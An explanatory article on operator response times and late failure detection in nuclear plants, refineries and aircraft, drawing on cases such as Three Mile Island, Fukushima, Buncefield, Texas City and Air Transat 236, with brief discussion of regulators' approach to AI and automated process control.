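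The NRC never made the standard a general requirement. In a 1982 analysis, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic safety controls fail once in 10,000. The estimated benefit of automating more actions was very uncertain. In 1995 the agency's staff proposed adopting the standard, but its advisory committee, the ACRS, objected. According to ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the committee could not review the technical basis for the standard's times. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new rules because it judged that better training, simulators and procedures had dealt with the concern.

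Companies still use the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* to justify manual actions. The current edition dates from 2019, and the society reaffirmed it in 2024.

Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey shows how such a justification can go wrong. After a leak, operators there would have to switch the emergency pumps to another water source before a tank ran dry. In 1996 the plant's owner changed the procedure and assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that the company lacked adequate evidence for this in the most demanding case, when a particular valve fails to close. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, so nobody had timed a crew dealing with it. The company also had not allowed for operator mistakes.

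### When the clock starts

A 30-minute rule is of little use unless it is clear when the 30 minutes begin. In comments on an industry paper about manual actions, NRC staff asked several times whether the paper's time limits ran from the start of an event or from the first sign of it (NRC, 2008).

European practice differs on when to start counting the time. The association of western European regulators, WENRA, counts from the event that causes the fault. ONR counts from the moment the control room shows that the plant needs a safety system.

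Whether the 30 minutes are counted from the fault or from the first alarm can decide whether a plant needs automation. Suppose a fault starts at noon, the first alarm sounds at 12:20, and someone must act by 12:45. If the count starts at the fault, the plant passes, because nobody has to act before 12:30. ONR's rule starts the count at the alarm, so the analysis cannot rely on the crew until 12:50, and the designer has to automate the response or provide an earlier alarm.

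ONR's way of counting time allows for a late alarm, but not for a missing or false one. A safety case must state how long the plant will take to detect a fault and alert the crew, and that figure assumes the instruments report the fault. If they do not, the time available runs down before the crew's half hour has begun.

The industry paper also proposed that two separate alarms would let operators start the right emergency procedure with almost no time for diagnosis. NRC staff called this unrealistic, because an accident combined with a failure of digital equipment would set off a cascade of alarms. They added that analysts should consider partial as well as complete display failures. A partial failure can be harder to notice, like the wrong advice in the AutoCAMS experiments. In 2020, the NRC added guidance on degraded displays and controls to its control room standards.

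### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Within about eight seconds, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

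A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes before anyone blocked the flow.

The automatic safety systems worked as designed. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. But less than three minutes later, the operators turned off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from another. They did this because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the coolant at high pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressuriser while the reactor as a whole was losing coolant, and no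 instrument showed the water level in the core.

The water fell below the top of the core a little under two hours after the valve stuck, and severe damage followed. Detection took well over two hours, so the time margin was negative. The operators had created this deadline themselves by acting on a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if people had left the emergency cooling on.

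A light showing the valve's true position would probably have changed the outcome. The operators could close a second valve in the same pipe from the control room, so the correction took very little time once they understood the problem. There were other signs of the leak. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had leaked before the accident and operators were used to high readings. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping coolant were on a panel behind the main controls. A supervisor from another shift, who had come in to help, eventually suspected the valve and had the second one closed. Almost another hour passed before the crew restored a high flow of emergency water.

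A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The operators there also misread the rising level and cut back the emergency water, but they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes and the core was unharmed. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and so produced much less decay heat, which makes the comparison inexact. Still, it shows how much earlier detection can help when the correction is easy.

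ONR's present rule against turning off a safety system that is working correctly addresses the mistake at Three Mile Island. The rule is hard to apply because too much emergency water can also cause an accident. The industry paper that NRC staff reviewed describes emergency pumps starting unnecessarily. The pressuriser fills, water flows through a safety valve that normally releases steam, and the valve may stick open. Operators may have less than ten minutes to stop the pumps. A lock that prevented them from doing so would help during a real leak but cause harm during a false alarm, so the design still depends on instruments that show which is happening.

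Investigations of the accident led the NRC to put more effort into control rooms, procedures and training, according to its *Section 4 Human Factors Issues*. A longer grace period would not have been enough by itself, because the crew had well over an hour before the core was in danger and spent it working on the wrong problem.

### Three days without an operator

Newer designs allow more time by using passive cooling, which relies on gravity, natural circulation and stored water instead of powered pumps. According to NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, the US industry's target for large passive reactors is that safety systems should work for 72 hours without operators or outside help. After that, people may need pumps or other active equipment to refill the water supplies. By then, according to the approximation above, a large reactor is producing about a quarter of the heat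 it produced half an hour after shutdown.

Developers of small reactors claim even longer times. GE Vernova Hitachi promises at least seven days of cooling without power or operator action for its BWRX-300. NuScale says its reactor can cool itself indefinitely without operators, power or extra water. Small cores help because they produce less heat, and a large pool around or above a reactor can absorb that heat for a long time. These claims concern how the equipment will perform in analysed accidents, and neither company has years of commercial operation with these designs to support them.

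Even a passive system usually cannot start until at least one valve changes position, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix D*. If the valve stays closed, a three-day supply of water in the tank is of no use.

### The condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which began operating in 1971, had an early kind of passive cooling. Steam from the reactor rose into two isolation condensers, where it passed through tubes in tanks of cold water, condensed and flowed back down into the reactor. With their valves open, the condensers could cool the core for about eight hours before anyone had to refill the tanks.

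On 11 March 2011, the condensers started automatically after an earthquake shut the reactor down. They cooled it so quickly that operators began opening and closing a valve to control the cooling rate. At about 3:37 p.m., a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out almost all of its electrical power, including the batteries that supplied the controls and instruments.

The condensers had a safety circuit that closed their valves if it detected a broken pipe. Its designers had made it close the valves when it lost power too, in case a pipe broke while the circuit was dead. When the batteries failed, the circuit signaled the valves to close. Some valves may have lost their own power before closing fully, but the condensers did little or no cooling from then on.

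This was a systemic failure, like the one on the 737 MAX, and it was also silent, because the lights showing the valves' positions had gone dark along with nearly everything else in the control room. Nobody on shift had really needed the condensers before that day.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, later calculated that water fell to the top of the fuel at about 6:10 p.m. and that damage began at about 6:50. By that estimate, the time available was a little over three hours. At 6:18, some of the indicator lights came back on and showed the operators that valves were closed. The operators opened the valves and saw steam, but it soon stopped. Fearing that the condenser had run out of water, they closed a valve again a few minutes later.

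Staff at the site's emergency response centre, in a separate building, did not learn this. They believed that the condensers were cooling the reactor until almost midnight, when they concluded otherwise from a high pressure reading in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Their detection delay was more than eight hours, and they learned of the failure about five hours after fuel damage began.

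They had received a warning much earlier. For a short time before 5 p.m., operators in the control room could read the reactor's water level, and it was falling. From those readings, engineers at the centre predicted at about 5:15 that the water would reach the top of the fuel within an hour. A working condenser should have prevented that, but nobody concluded that the condenser had stopped. A faulty gauge later showed the water safely above the fuel.

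A correct reading at 3:40 would have helped less than one at Three Mile Island, because the failure was much harder to put right. Without normal power, workers had to either find another way to open the condenser's valves, some of which they could not reach, or lower the pressure in the reactor and pump in water with fire engines. They had to work in the dark, among debris, with more waves possible. Fire engines did not start injecting water until the next day, before dawn. The Japanese government's investigation committee criticised the delay that the misunderstanding caused. An earlier start would have improved the chances of limiting the damage, but three hours may not have been enough to prevent it.

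The BWRX-300 also uses isolation condensers, but its designers reversed the response to a power failure, so the valves that start the cooling open when they lose power. This removes the particular problem at Unit 1. A loss of control power can now start the cooling when nobody wants it, but that is usually much easier to put right.

### Remote operation and artificial intelligence

If a reactor can go for days without human action, its owner may reasonably ask whether anyone needs to be in the control room. Some developers of very small reactors want to supervise several from one distant centre, with automation running each plant.

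The rules for existing US power reactors do not allow this. In 2025 they still required a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor at all times, and a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor was running. A framework that the NRC proposed in October 2024 would let plants that do not depend on human action to stay safe use operators with a simpler kind of licence. In May 2025, an executive order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and to create a faster way to license very small reactors.

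The NRC's strategic plan on artificial intelligence for 2023 to 2027 distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from software that only offers information to software that acts without human intervention. The agency expects to examine systems more closely as their autonomy increases. In 2024, it joined the British and Canadian regulators in recommending that companies also consider how serious the consequences of a failure would be. Commercial uses have mostly stayed at the lower levels of autonomy. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, for example, introduced a generative AI tool that helps staff search technical documents.

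The NRC already adjusts its scrutiny of manual actions to the risk they carry. Under guidance published in 2000, it judges a temporary change by multiplying the added yearly risk of core damage by the time the change will last. Suppose replacing an automatic action with a manual one adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If the change lasts 18 days, the added risk is about 1 in 2 million, just below the level at which the guidance calls for a human factors review. If it lasts for months, reviewers will want evidence that operators can do the job. Regulators could apply the same reasoning to a period when an AI system or a remote operator stands in for the usual crew.

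If a reactor has three days of passive cooling, a remote operator who takes ten extra minutes to respond uses very little of the available time. The operator's ability to find out the plant's condition from a distance matters more. At Fukushima, the emergency centre was on the same site as the control room, yet its staff still believed the condenser was working more than five hours after the operators had seen that its valves were closed.

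## Chemical plants and refineries: overfilling, shutdown and restart

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it and drawing off the vapour and the remaining liquid. Unlike a reactor core, it has no decay heat. If operators stop the feed and put out the furnace, the column cools down and they can leave it alone. Much of a refinery has such a safe state, so people who notice a failure late can often still shut the equipment down. But shutting down is expensive and restarting is dangerous, so operators have reasons to keep the plant running.

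### The layers that meet a deviation

Process plants have several layers of protection, each meant to work if the earlier ones fail. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes these layers and applies them to a column that recovers xylene, a petrochemical.

The control system is the first layer of protection and normally holds the column at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. If a valve on the vapour line at the top closes, the vapour cannot escape, and the control system may be unable to bring the pressure back down. An alarm then sounds, and an operator has to find the cause and correct it. If the pressure keeps rising, a separate safety system trips the unit, for instance by shutting off the furnace. A relief valve then opens and sends the contents to a flare, which burns them. If the column still releases its contents, emergency crews and barriers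 around the equipment limit the harm.

Akintoye and Harrow assess whether the alarm layer has time to work by estimating how long the process takes to get from the alarm setting to the equipment's limit, then checking the estimate in a computer simulation. They count from the alarm, so their figure is shorter than the process safety time in IEC 61511.

The column's alarm is set at 0.9 bar and its pressure limit is 5.3 bar. An operator would have 20 minutes to respond only if the pressure rose by no more than 0.22 bar a minute, but in the simulation it rose much faster. Two other faults, a falling liquid level and an overheating compressor, also developed too fast to leave 20 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as protection against any of the three, so protection depends on the automatic trip.

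### When an operator's response counts

Two sets of standards govern whether a company may rely on an operator to answer an alarm. One set, the American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, covers the alarms themselves. Under these standards, a company has to review each proposed alarm and record its cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* describes an alarm's purpose as telling the operator about a condition that requires a response, so a message that requires none should not be an alarm.

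IEC 61511, a standard for protective systems, allows an operator to be part of one. The requirements depend on the risk reduction factor the company claims, which is one divided by the chance that the protection fails when needed. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, alarms that protect against major accidents need more testing, training and documentation than ordinary ones. If the company claims a factor above 10, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses must together meet IEC 61511.

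Analysts multiply the layers' chances of failure to estimate how often an accident will happen:

accident frequency = failure frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose a tank's level control fails once in 10 years, the operator misses one alarm in 10, and the automatic trip fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows once in 10,000 years. This holds only if the failures are independent, which they are not if the safeguards share a gauge.

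Companies disagree about how much to rely on operators' responses to alarms. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some credit alarms with no risk reduction, while others claim a risk reduction factor of up to 100. A factor of 10, which assumes that the response works 90 per cent of the time, is common. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asked whether companies do enough to ensure that it does.

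That 90 per cent success rate has to cover the equipment as well as the operator. If the sensor and valve together fail three times in 100, the operator can fail only about seven times in 100. For a hundredfold reduction in risk, the equipment and operator together can fail only once in 100 times, which is the rate the NRC assumed for trained operators alone early in a nuclear accident.

A worked example from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) shows how analysts apply the independence rule. Operators draw liquid from pressurised spheres and must switch spheres before one runs low. The analysts did not count the ordinary low-level alarm because it depends on the level reading that could cause the problem. They accepted a second alarm, from the safety system's own level sensor, as a possible layer of protection because operators would have more than an hour to switch.

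Companies also set a minimum response time. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, from The Petro Solutions, gives a typical minimum of 10 to 15 minutes if the operator can act from the control room, and considerably longer if someone has to go out into the plant. Akintoye and Harrow cite 20 to 30 minutes from EEMUA 191, a widely used alarm guide. Under the 20-to-30-minute standard, an alarm at 90 per cent on the invented storage tank would qualify, since it leaves an hour, but one at 98 per cent would not.

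The required action is usually simple. The minimum time is long partly because operators are almost always doing something else when an alarm sounds, and nobody can predict what state the rest of the plant will be in (Process Improvement Institute, 2011).

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire in one of them. Operators shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

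HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* traces the explosion five hours later to a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into a vessel whose only open outlet was the relief system. The liquid overwhelmed the flare system, and a pipe broke at the outlet of the flare drum, a vessel meant to catch liquid before it reaches the flare. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre puts the explosion 30 seconds after the pipe broke, so by then there was almost no time to act.

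An article by Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, quotes the official investigation's finding that a high-level alarm on the flare drum went off 25 minutes before the explosion. That much warning is within the range that EEMUA 191 recommends, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had seen the alarm.

In the last 10.7 minutes, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Split evenly between them, that left 4.7 seconds for each alarm. ISA-18.2 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood that one operator cannot manage, and each operator's share was almost 13 times that. At times during the morning, they did nothing but acknowledge alarms.

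The alarm priorities did not help the operators choose what to deal with first, because 87 per cent of the system's 2,040 alarms, or about 1,775, were high priority. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, which might have shown that liquid was building up in the vessel.

In a flood of alarms, the time available to respond can't be assumed to start when the relevant alarm sounds. The flare drum alarm sounded on time, but the operators did not detect the problem until the pipe broke. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting it down would have stopped the flow of liquid even if nobody had found the faulty valve. The explosion killed nobody, partly because it happened on a Sunday, but the last fires burned until Tuesday evening.

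### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

The invented tank in earlier sections resembles a real one at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. *Buncefield*, the account by British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority) of the causes of the accident there, gives these times for the night of 10 to 11 December 2005.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:50 p.m. | A pipeline starts delivering petrol to Tank 912 |
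| 3:05 a.m. | The level gauge sticks while the tank keeps filling |
| 5:37 a.m. | Petrol starts to overflow |
| 6:01 a.m. | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

The supervisors had 2 hours and 32 minutes to notice the problem before the tank overflowed. They relied on alarms, but all three of the gauge's alarms depended on the level it was no longer measuring. The system had one screen, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors were also confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

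A separate high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically. The switch had a test lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this, the installer thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and nobody fitted it. After each test, the lever was left either in a position that disabled the switch or where it could fall into that position. The usual formula for hidden failures assumes that a test leaves a device in working order, but at Buncefield testing could disable the switch.

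The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. Because this worked, they did not always record a fault, and nobody found out why the gauge kept sticking. These quick repairs left the depot more dependent on a switch that did not work.

Comparing the tank's level with the fuel being delivered could have exposed the stuck gauge. The Joint Research Centre reports that the gauge system could raise an alarm if a tank's level did not change as the operator had said it would. This function apparently had not been set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and operators had not been using it properly. The British regulators, however, describe an alarm for such discrepancies as a feature of later versions of the system.

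The supervisors could not easily make the comparison themselves, because they had no direct reading of the flow in this pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. At 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1,400 cubic metres entered the tank between the gauge sticking and the overflow. At 900, the same volume would have entered in 93 minutes. The time available therefore depended on a flow rate that people elsewhere controlled.

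Stopping the flow was also harder than it looked, because nobody had ever connected the red emergency stop button on the screen. To stop the pipeline, the supervisors had to telephone another terminal, set off the high-level switch or use a call point on a neighbouring site. Even so, a phone call takes minutes, and they had two and a half hours. Staff prioritised this pipeline over another because they feared a financial penalty for slowing or stopping it.

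Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapour cloud before the control room staff did. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire spread to over 20 tanks and lasted five days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

### What a late shutdown costs

At Buncefield, catching the failure late but in time might have led to a delayed delivery and a penalty. In a running refinery, a late catch can cost much more. Suppose a unit processes 20,000 barrels a day and earns $10 a barrel after paying for its feed. A faulty sensor spoils the product for six hours before anyone notices, and the company has to reprocess 5,000 barrels at $8 each.

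| Outcome | Additional cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Operators correct the fault while the unit runs | $40,000 of reprocessing | $40,000 |
| They have to shut down and restart | $800,000 for four days' lost output, $80,000 of material burned in the flare | $920,000 |
| The fault has also ruined the catalyst | $2 million for new catalyst, $2 million for ten more days' lost output | $4.92 million |

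With these invented figures, noticing the fault after one hour instead of six saves only about $33,000 in reprocessing, but over $900,000 if it lets the operators avoid a shutdown.

Published estimates of the production lost in a refinery trip are scarce and should be treated with caution. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, put the loss at easily more than $1 million an hour. For a refinery that processes 250,000 barrels a day, that is $96 a barrel, which is closer to the price of the fuel than to the profit on it. But a refinery that is shut down also saves the money it would have spent on crude oil. If it normally earns $15 a barrel after paying for the crude, it loses about $156,000 an hour, or $3.75 million a day.

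For comparison, a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant that sells electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue for each day it is shut. Nearly all of this is a net loss, because the plant saves little on fuel. A three-day outage would cost $3.6 million before any repairs.

A trip in one unit can also force other equipment that shares its steam, power or feed to stop, even though nothing is wrong with that equipment. PTQ describes a refinery project in which losing the steam supply could have set off a cascade of safety shutdowns.

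Late detection can also lead to pollution. In March 2008, a pipe leaked while a French refinery was loading fuel oil onto a ship. According to the French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, the staff took five hours to detect the leak. By then 478 tonnes had escaped, and 180 tonnes had reached the Loire estuary. If the pipe leaked at a steady rate, stopping the leak after an hour would have cut the spill to about 96 tonnes.

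### Why restarting is hazardous

A shutdown is safer than an uncorrected failure, but the plant must then be restarted, which is risky. Temperatures, pressures and levels all change at once during a start-up. Operators do by hand what the control system normally does, and may have to bypass protections that only suit normal running.

The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives two estimates of the danger of start-up. The oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and found incidents ten times more likely during start-up than during normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, put the ratio at five.

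If these ratios compare equal lengths of time, a one-day start-up carries as much risk as five to ten days of normal running. But the Center also stated that most incidents happen during start-up. At five times the hourly risk of normal running, that would be true only if plants spent more than a sixth of their time starting up. If the ratios instead compare total numbers of incidents, the hourly risk during start-up is far higher.

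The French ministry's study of 325 accidents involving automation found a similar pattern. More than half of those involving the computers and control rooms that process a plant's data happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart. The ministry did not compare this share with the time plants spend in each state, so the study does not give accident rates. It also found that monitoring mistakes caused more of these accidents than failed components did.

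Because restarting a plant is risky, needless shutdowns, called spurious trips, are a safety problem as well as an expense. Engineers can reduce them by adding sensors and requiring more than one to agree before the plant shuts down. Suppose each sensor falsely signals danger once in 20 years and takes three days to repair. Suppose each also has the hidden failure rate used earlier, two per million hours, and is tested yearly.

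| Arrangement | Spurious trips | Chance that the sensors miss a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Once in 20 years | 0.9% |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | Once in 10 years | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two can trip the plant | Once in about 8,100 years | 0.03% |

With three sensors, a spurious trip requires a second false signal while the first sensor is under repair. If each sensor gives false signals at a rate s and takes time r to repair, the spurious trip rate is 3s × 2sr, or 6s²r. At $920,000 for each shutdown, spurious trips would cost $92,000 a year with two sensors and little more than $100 with three. Faults that affect several sensors at once make the real costs higher, but the third sensor usually still saves more than it costs.

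Without such an arrangement, operators learn that most trips are unnecessary and look for ways to avoid them. They may bypass the trip, wait for a second sign of trouble or run the plant far from the trip setting. Running far from the setting can look like good practice because the plant runs more smoothly, but it contributed to the accident at Texas City.

### Three hours of filling at Texas City

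On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. The written procedure was to keep the liquid at the bottom at 50 per cent of the level sensor's range, which was only 1.5 metres. In practice, operators kept it much higher because the level tended to drop during a start-up, and if the flow from the bottom of the tower stopped, an automatic trip would shut down the furnace and end the start-up. The trip protected the furnace tubes from overheating, but it was a nuisance to operators trying to get the unit running.

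The night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99 per cent. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the incident. A second, independent alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The tower already held more liquid than the sensor could measure.

The day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 a.m. The control board operator kept the tower's outlet valve closed because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. Liquid flowed into the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day, and little or none came out. The CSB later calculated the true liquid level in the tower.

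| Time | Actual level | Displayed level |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 4 metres | 2.7 metres |
| 11:16 a.m. | 20 metres | 2.6 metres |
| 11:50 a.m. | 30 metres | 2.6 metres |
| 12:42 p.m. | 43 metres | 2.4 metres |
| 1:04 p.m. | 48 metres | 2.4 metres |

The displayed level fell while the real one rose. The sensor was completely submerged and responded to the liquid's density. As the furnace heated the liquid, its density dropped and so did the reading. This looked right to the operator, who expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up.

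Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have revealed the problem. The outlet meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even with that error, the readings showed about 660 barrels an hour more entering the tower than leaving it. The screen that showed the product leaving the unit did not show the feed entering it, so the operator would have had to look up both numbers and subtract. The operator was also running two other units. BP's own guidelines called for extra experienced help during start-ups, but the only supervisor who knew the unit well left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody took over.

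At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The operators thought the bottom of the tower was too hot, as it had been in earlier start-ups, so they vented some vapour and turned down the furnace. They also began opening the outlet valve, and liquid finally flowed out at 12:59 p.m.

This was the right action, but it came so late that it made things worse for a time. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The extra heat made the liquid in the tower expand and start to boil. The level kept rising even after the amount of liquid had begun to fall, and at 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top.

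The weight of the liquid in that pipe opened three relief valves, which worked as designed and kept the tower from bursting. They released the liquid into a drum with an open stack, built in the 1950s and never connected to a flare. The drum's high-level alarm failed to sound, and the operators took this as a sign that no liquid had reached the drum. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m. The operators had shut off the furnace five seconds earlier, but the feed was still running.

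The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the drum, and injured 180. Losses exceeded $1.5 billion, about 1,600 times the cost of the hypothetical shutdown above. At 11:50 a.m. the operators still had 84 minutes before the tower overflowed. If they had known the true level, they could probably have stopped the feed and the furnace, losing only the attempted start-up.

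The operators had little chance of finding out that the tower was overfilling. They had reported the level sensor as faulty before the start-up, but supervisors put off the repair because the maintenance schedule left too little time. A glass gauge on the side of the tower had been too dirty to read for years. When technicians began checking the critical alarms the day before, a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was about to start. Some of the operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The CSB traced these failings to years of budget cuts and weak oversight by the company, and warned against blaming the operators alone.

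### Automated procedures and AI control

Much of what was missing at Texas City could have been provided without artificial intelligence. Yokogawa sells software that runs a start-up step by step, and argues that such software could have paused when the level alarm sounded and shown that no liquid was leaving the tower. Such software can wait for an operator to confirm each step or carry out the whole procedure by itself.

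Companies have also begun to let AI adjust the process directly. In early 2022, a program trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, controlled a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. It set valves that operators had adjusted by hand because conventional controllers could not do so adequately. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the program for regular use in 2023.

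A program like this belongs to the first layer of protection, along with the ordinary control loops, so the alarms and the trip still need their own sensors. A more capable controller may also hide a developing fault for longer, the problem Bainbridge described in simpler controllers.

The Japanese trial mainly provides evidence about normal running, but a large share of accidents happen during start-ups and upsets. These are also harder to learn from, because they are rare and the records include bad habits. Operators at Texas City had restarted the same unit 19 times in the five years before the accident, and most of those start-ups departed from the written procedure. A program trained to imitate them would probably have learned to keep the liquid level too high.

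## Slow failures that end in a fast collapse

A failure can develop slowly and still end fast. At Texas City, the tower filled for more than three hours, but the vapour cloud exploded six minutes after the tower overflowed. This can happen in at least three ways. Automation may compensate for a fault until it reaches its limit, an error may build up harmlessly until the process reaches a boundary, or a network may lose its spare capacity until one more loss makes the rest fail.

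### Compensation that runs out

Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a developing fault, and the longer it compensates for the fault, the less time people have to respond when it stops. Suppose a vessel holds 1,000 litres above its lowest safe level and has a leak that grows by 5 litres a minute every hour. An automatic feed replaces up to 50 litres a minute, so the level stays normal for ten hours. The reserve lasts about 106 minutes if the feed stops after one hour, but less than 20 minutes if it stops after ten.

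On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The crew tried to restart the engine but paid less attention to what the lost thrust was doing to the aircraft, because the autopilot was keeping it level. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot, which could not use the rudder, held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. The aircraft needed more correction as it slowed, until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft then began to bank to the right, and it rolled over and fell when the captain switched the autopilot off.

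The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco with a badly damaged aircraft and two people seriously injured. Australian Aviation's *Aerobatics in a Jumbo* puts the whole episode, including the fall of 31,500 feet, at four and a half minutes, so the slow phase can have lasted only a few minutes. During that time, the pilots could have seen the falling airspeed and the turned control wheel. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew noticed the engine problem at once, but didn't notice the developing loss of control because the autopilot's corrections masked it.

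The crew of Air Transat flight 236 did not know about the fault itself. On 24 August 2001, the Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. Nearly four hours into the flight, a fuel line in the right engine began to leak where it had rubbed against a hydraulic line, according to FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew*. The aircraft automatically moved fuel forward from its tail, which topped up the leaking side and delayed the warning that the wing tanks were out of balance.

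GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the Portuguese investigators' report, records that the crew noted the fuel imbalance at 5:33 a.m. Universal Time, almost an hour after the leak began. They opened a valve to feed the right engine from the left wing, which is the usual remedy for an imbalance but here sent fuel towards the leak. The written procedure contained a caution about leaks, but the captain carried out the procedure from memory and did not consider the caution, according to the FAA's case study *Airbus A330-243*.

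At 5:45 the pilots turned towards the Azores. *Air Transat Airbus A330-342 C-GITS flight TSC236* reports that three minutes later they had 7.0 tonnes of fuel left. They asked the cabin crew to look out of the windows for a leak, but the cabin crew saw nothing. The right engine stopped at 6:13 and the left one 13 minutes later. The pilots glided for about 19 minutes and landed safely on the island of Terceira.

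The slow phase lasted about 95 minutes, from the start of the leak until the first engine stopped. The earliest cue was an odd combination of high oil pressure and low oil temperature in the right engine. Albright's *Air Transat 236* explains that the crew took this for a faulty indication. They could have found a clearer cue by adding the fuel burned to the fuel still in the tanks, because the total no longer matched the amount loaded in Toronto. No display made that comparison for the crew, and the investigators asked for a warning that would.

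### Errors that build up

Nothing compensated for the fault on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, and the position error grew from the first hour. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to a letter from the NTSB (1997), the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and does not account for wind or current. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change.

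The autopilot checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres, according to a later letter from the NTSB (1998). After the cable failed, both positions came from dead reckoning, so they continued to agree as the ship drifted away from them.

The ship ran aground near Nantucket some 34 hours later, 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was, an average drift of about 930 metres an hour. If the autopilot had been comparing its estimated position with the ship's true position, a steady drift at this rate would have set off the alarm after 13 minutes.

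The crew had many other chances to notice the failure. According to BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, the receiver gave a brief alarm when it changed mode, then displayed a small "DR" for dead reckoning. It also displayed "SOL", which was meant to indicate that the satellite position was invalid or unavailable, according to another letter from the NTSB (1995). A second navigation system, the radio-based Loran-C, worked throughout, but the officer on the last watch regarded it as a backup and did not use it to check the GPS. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* adds that this officer twice reported seeing a buoy that was not there, and took no action on unexplained red lights or white water dead ahead.

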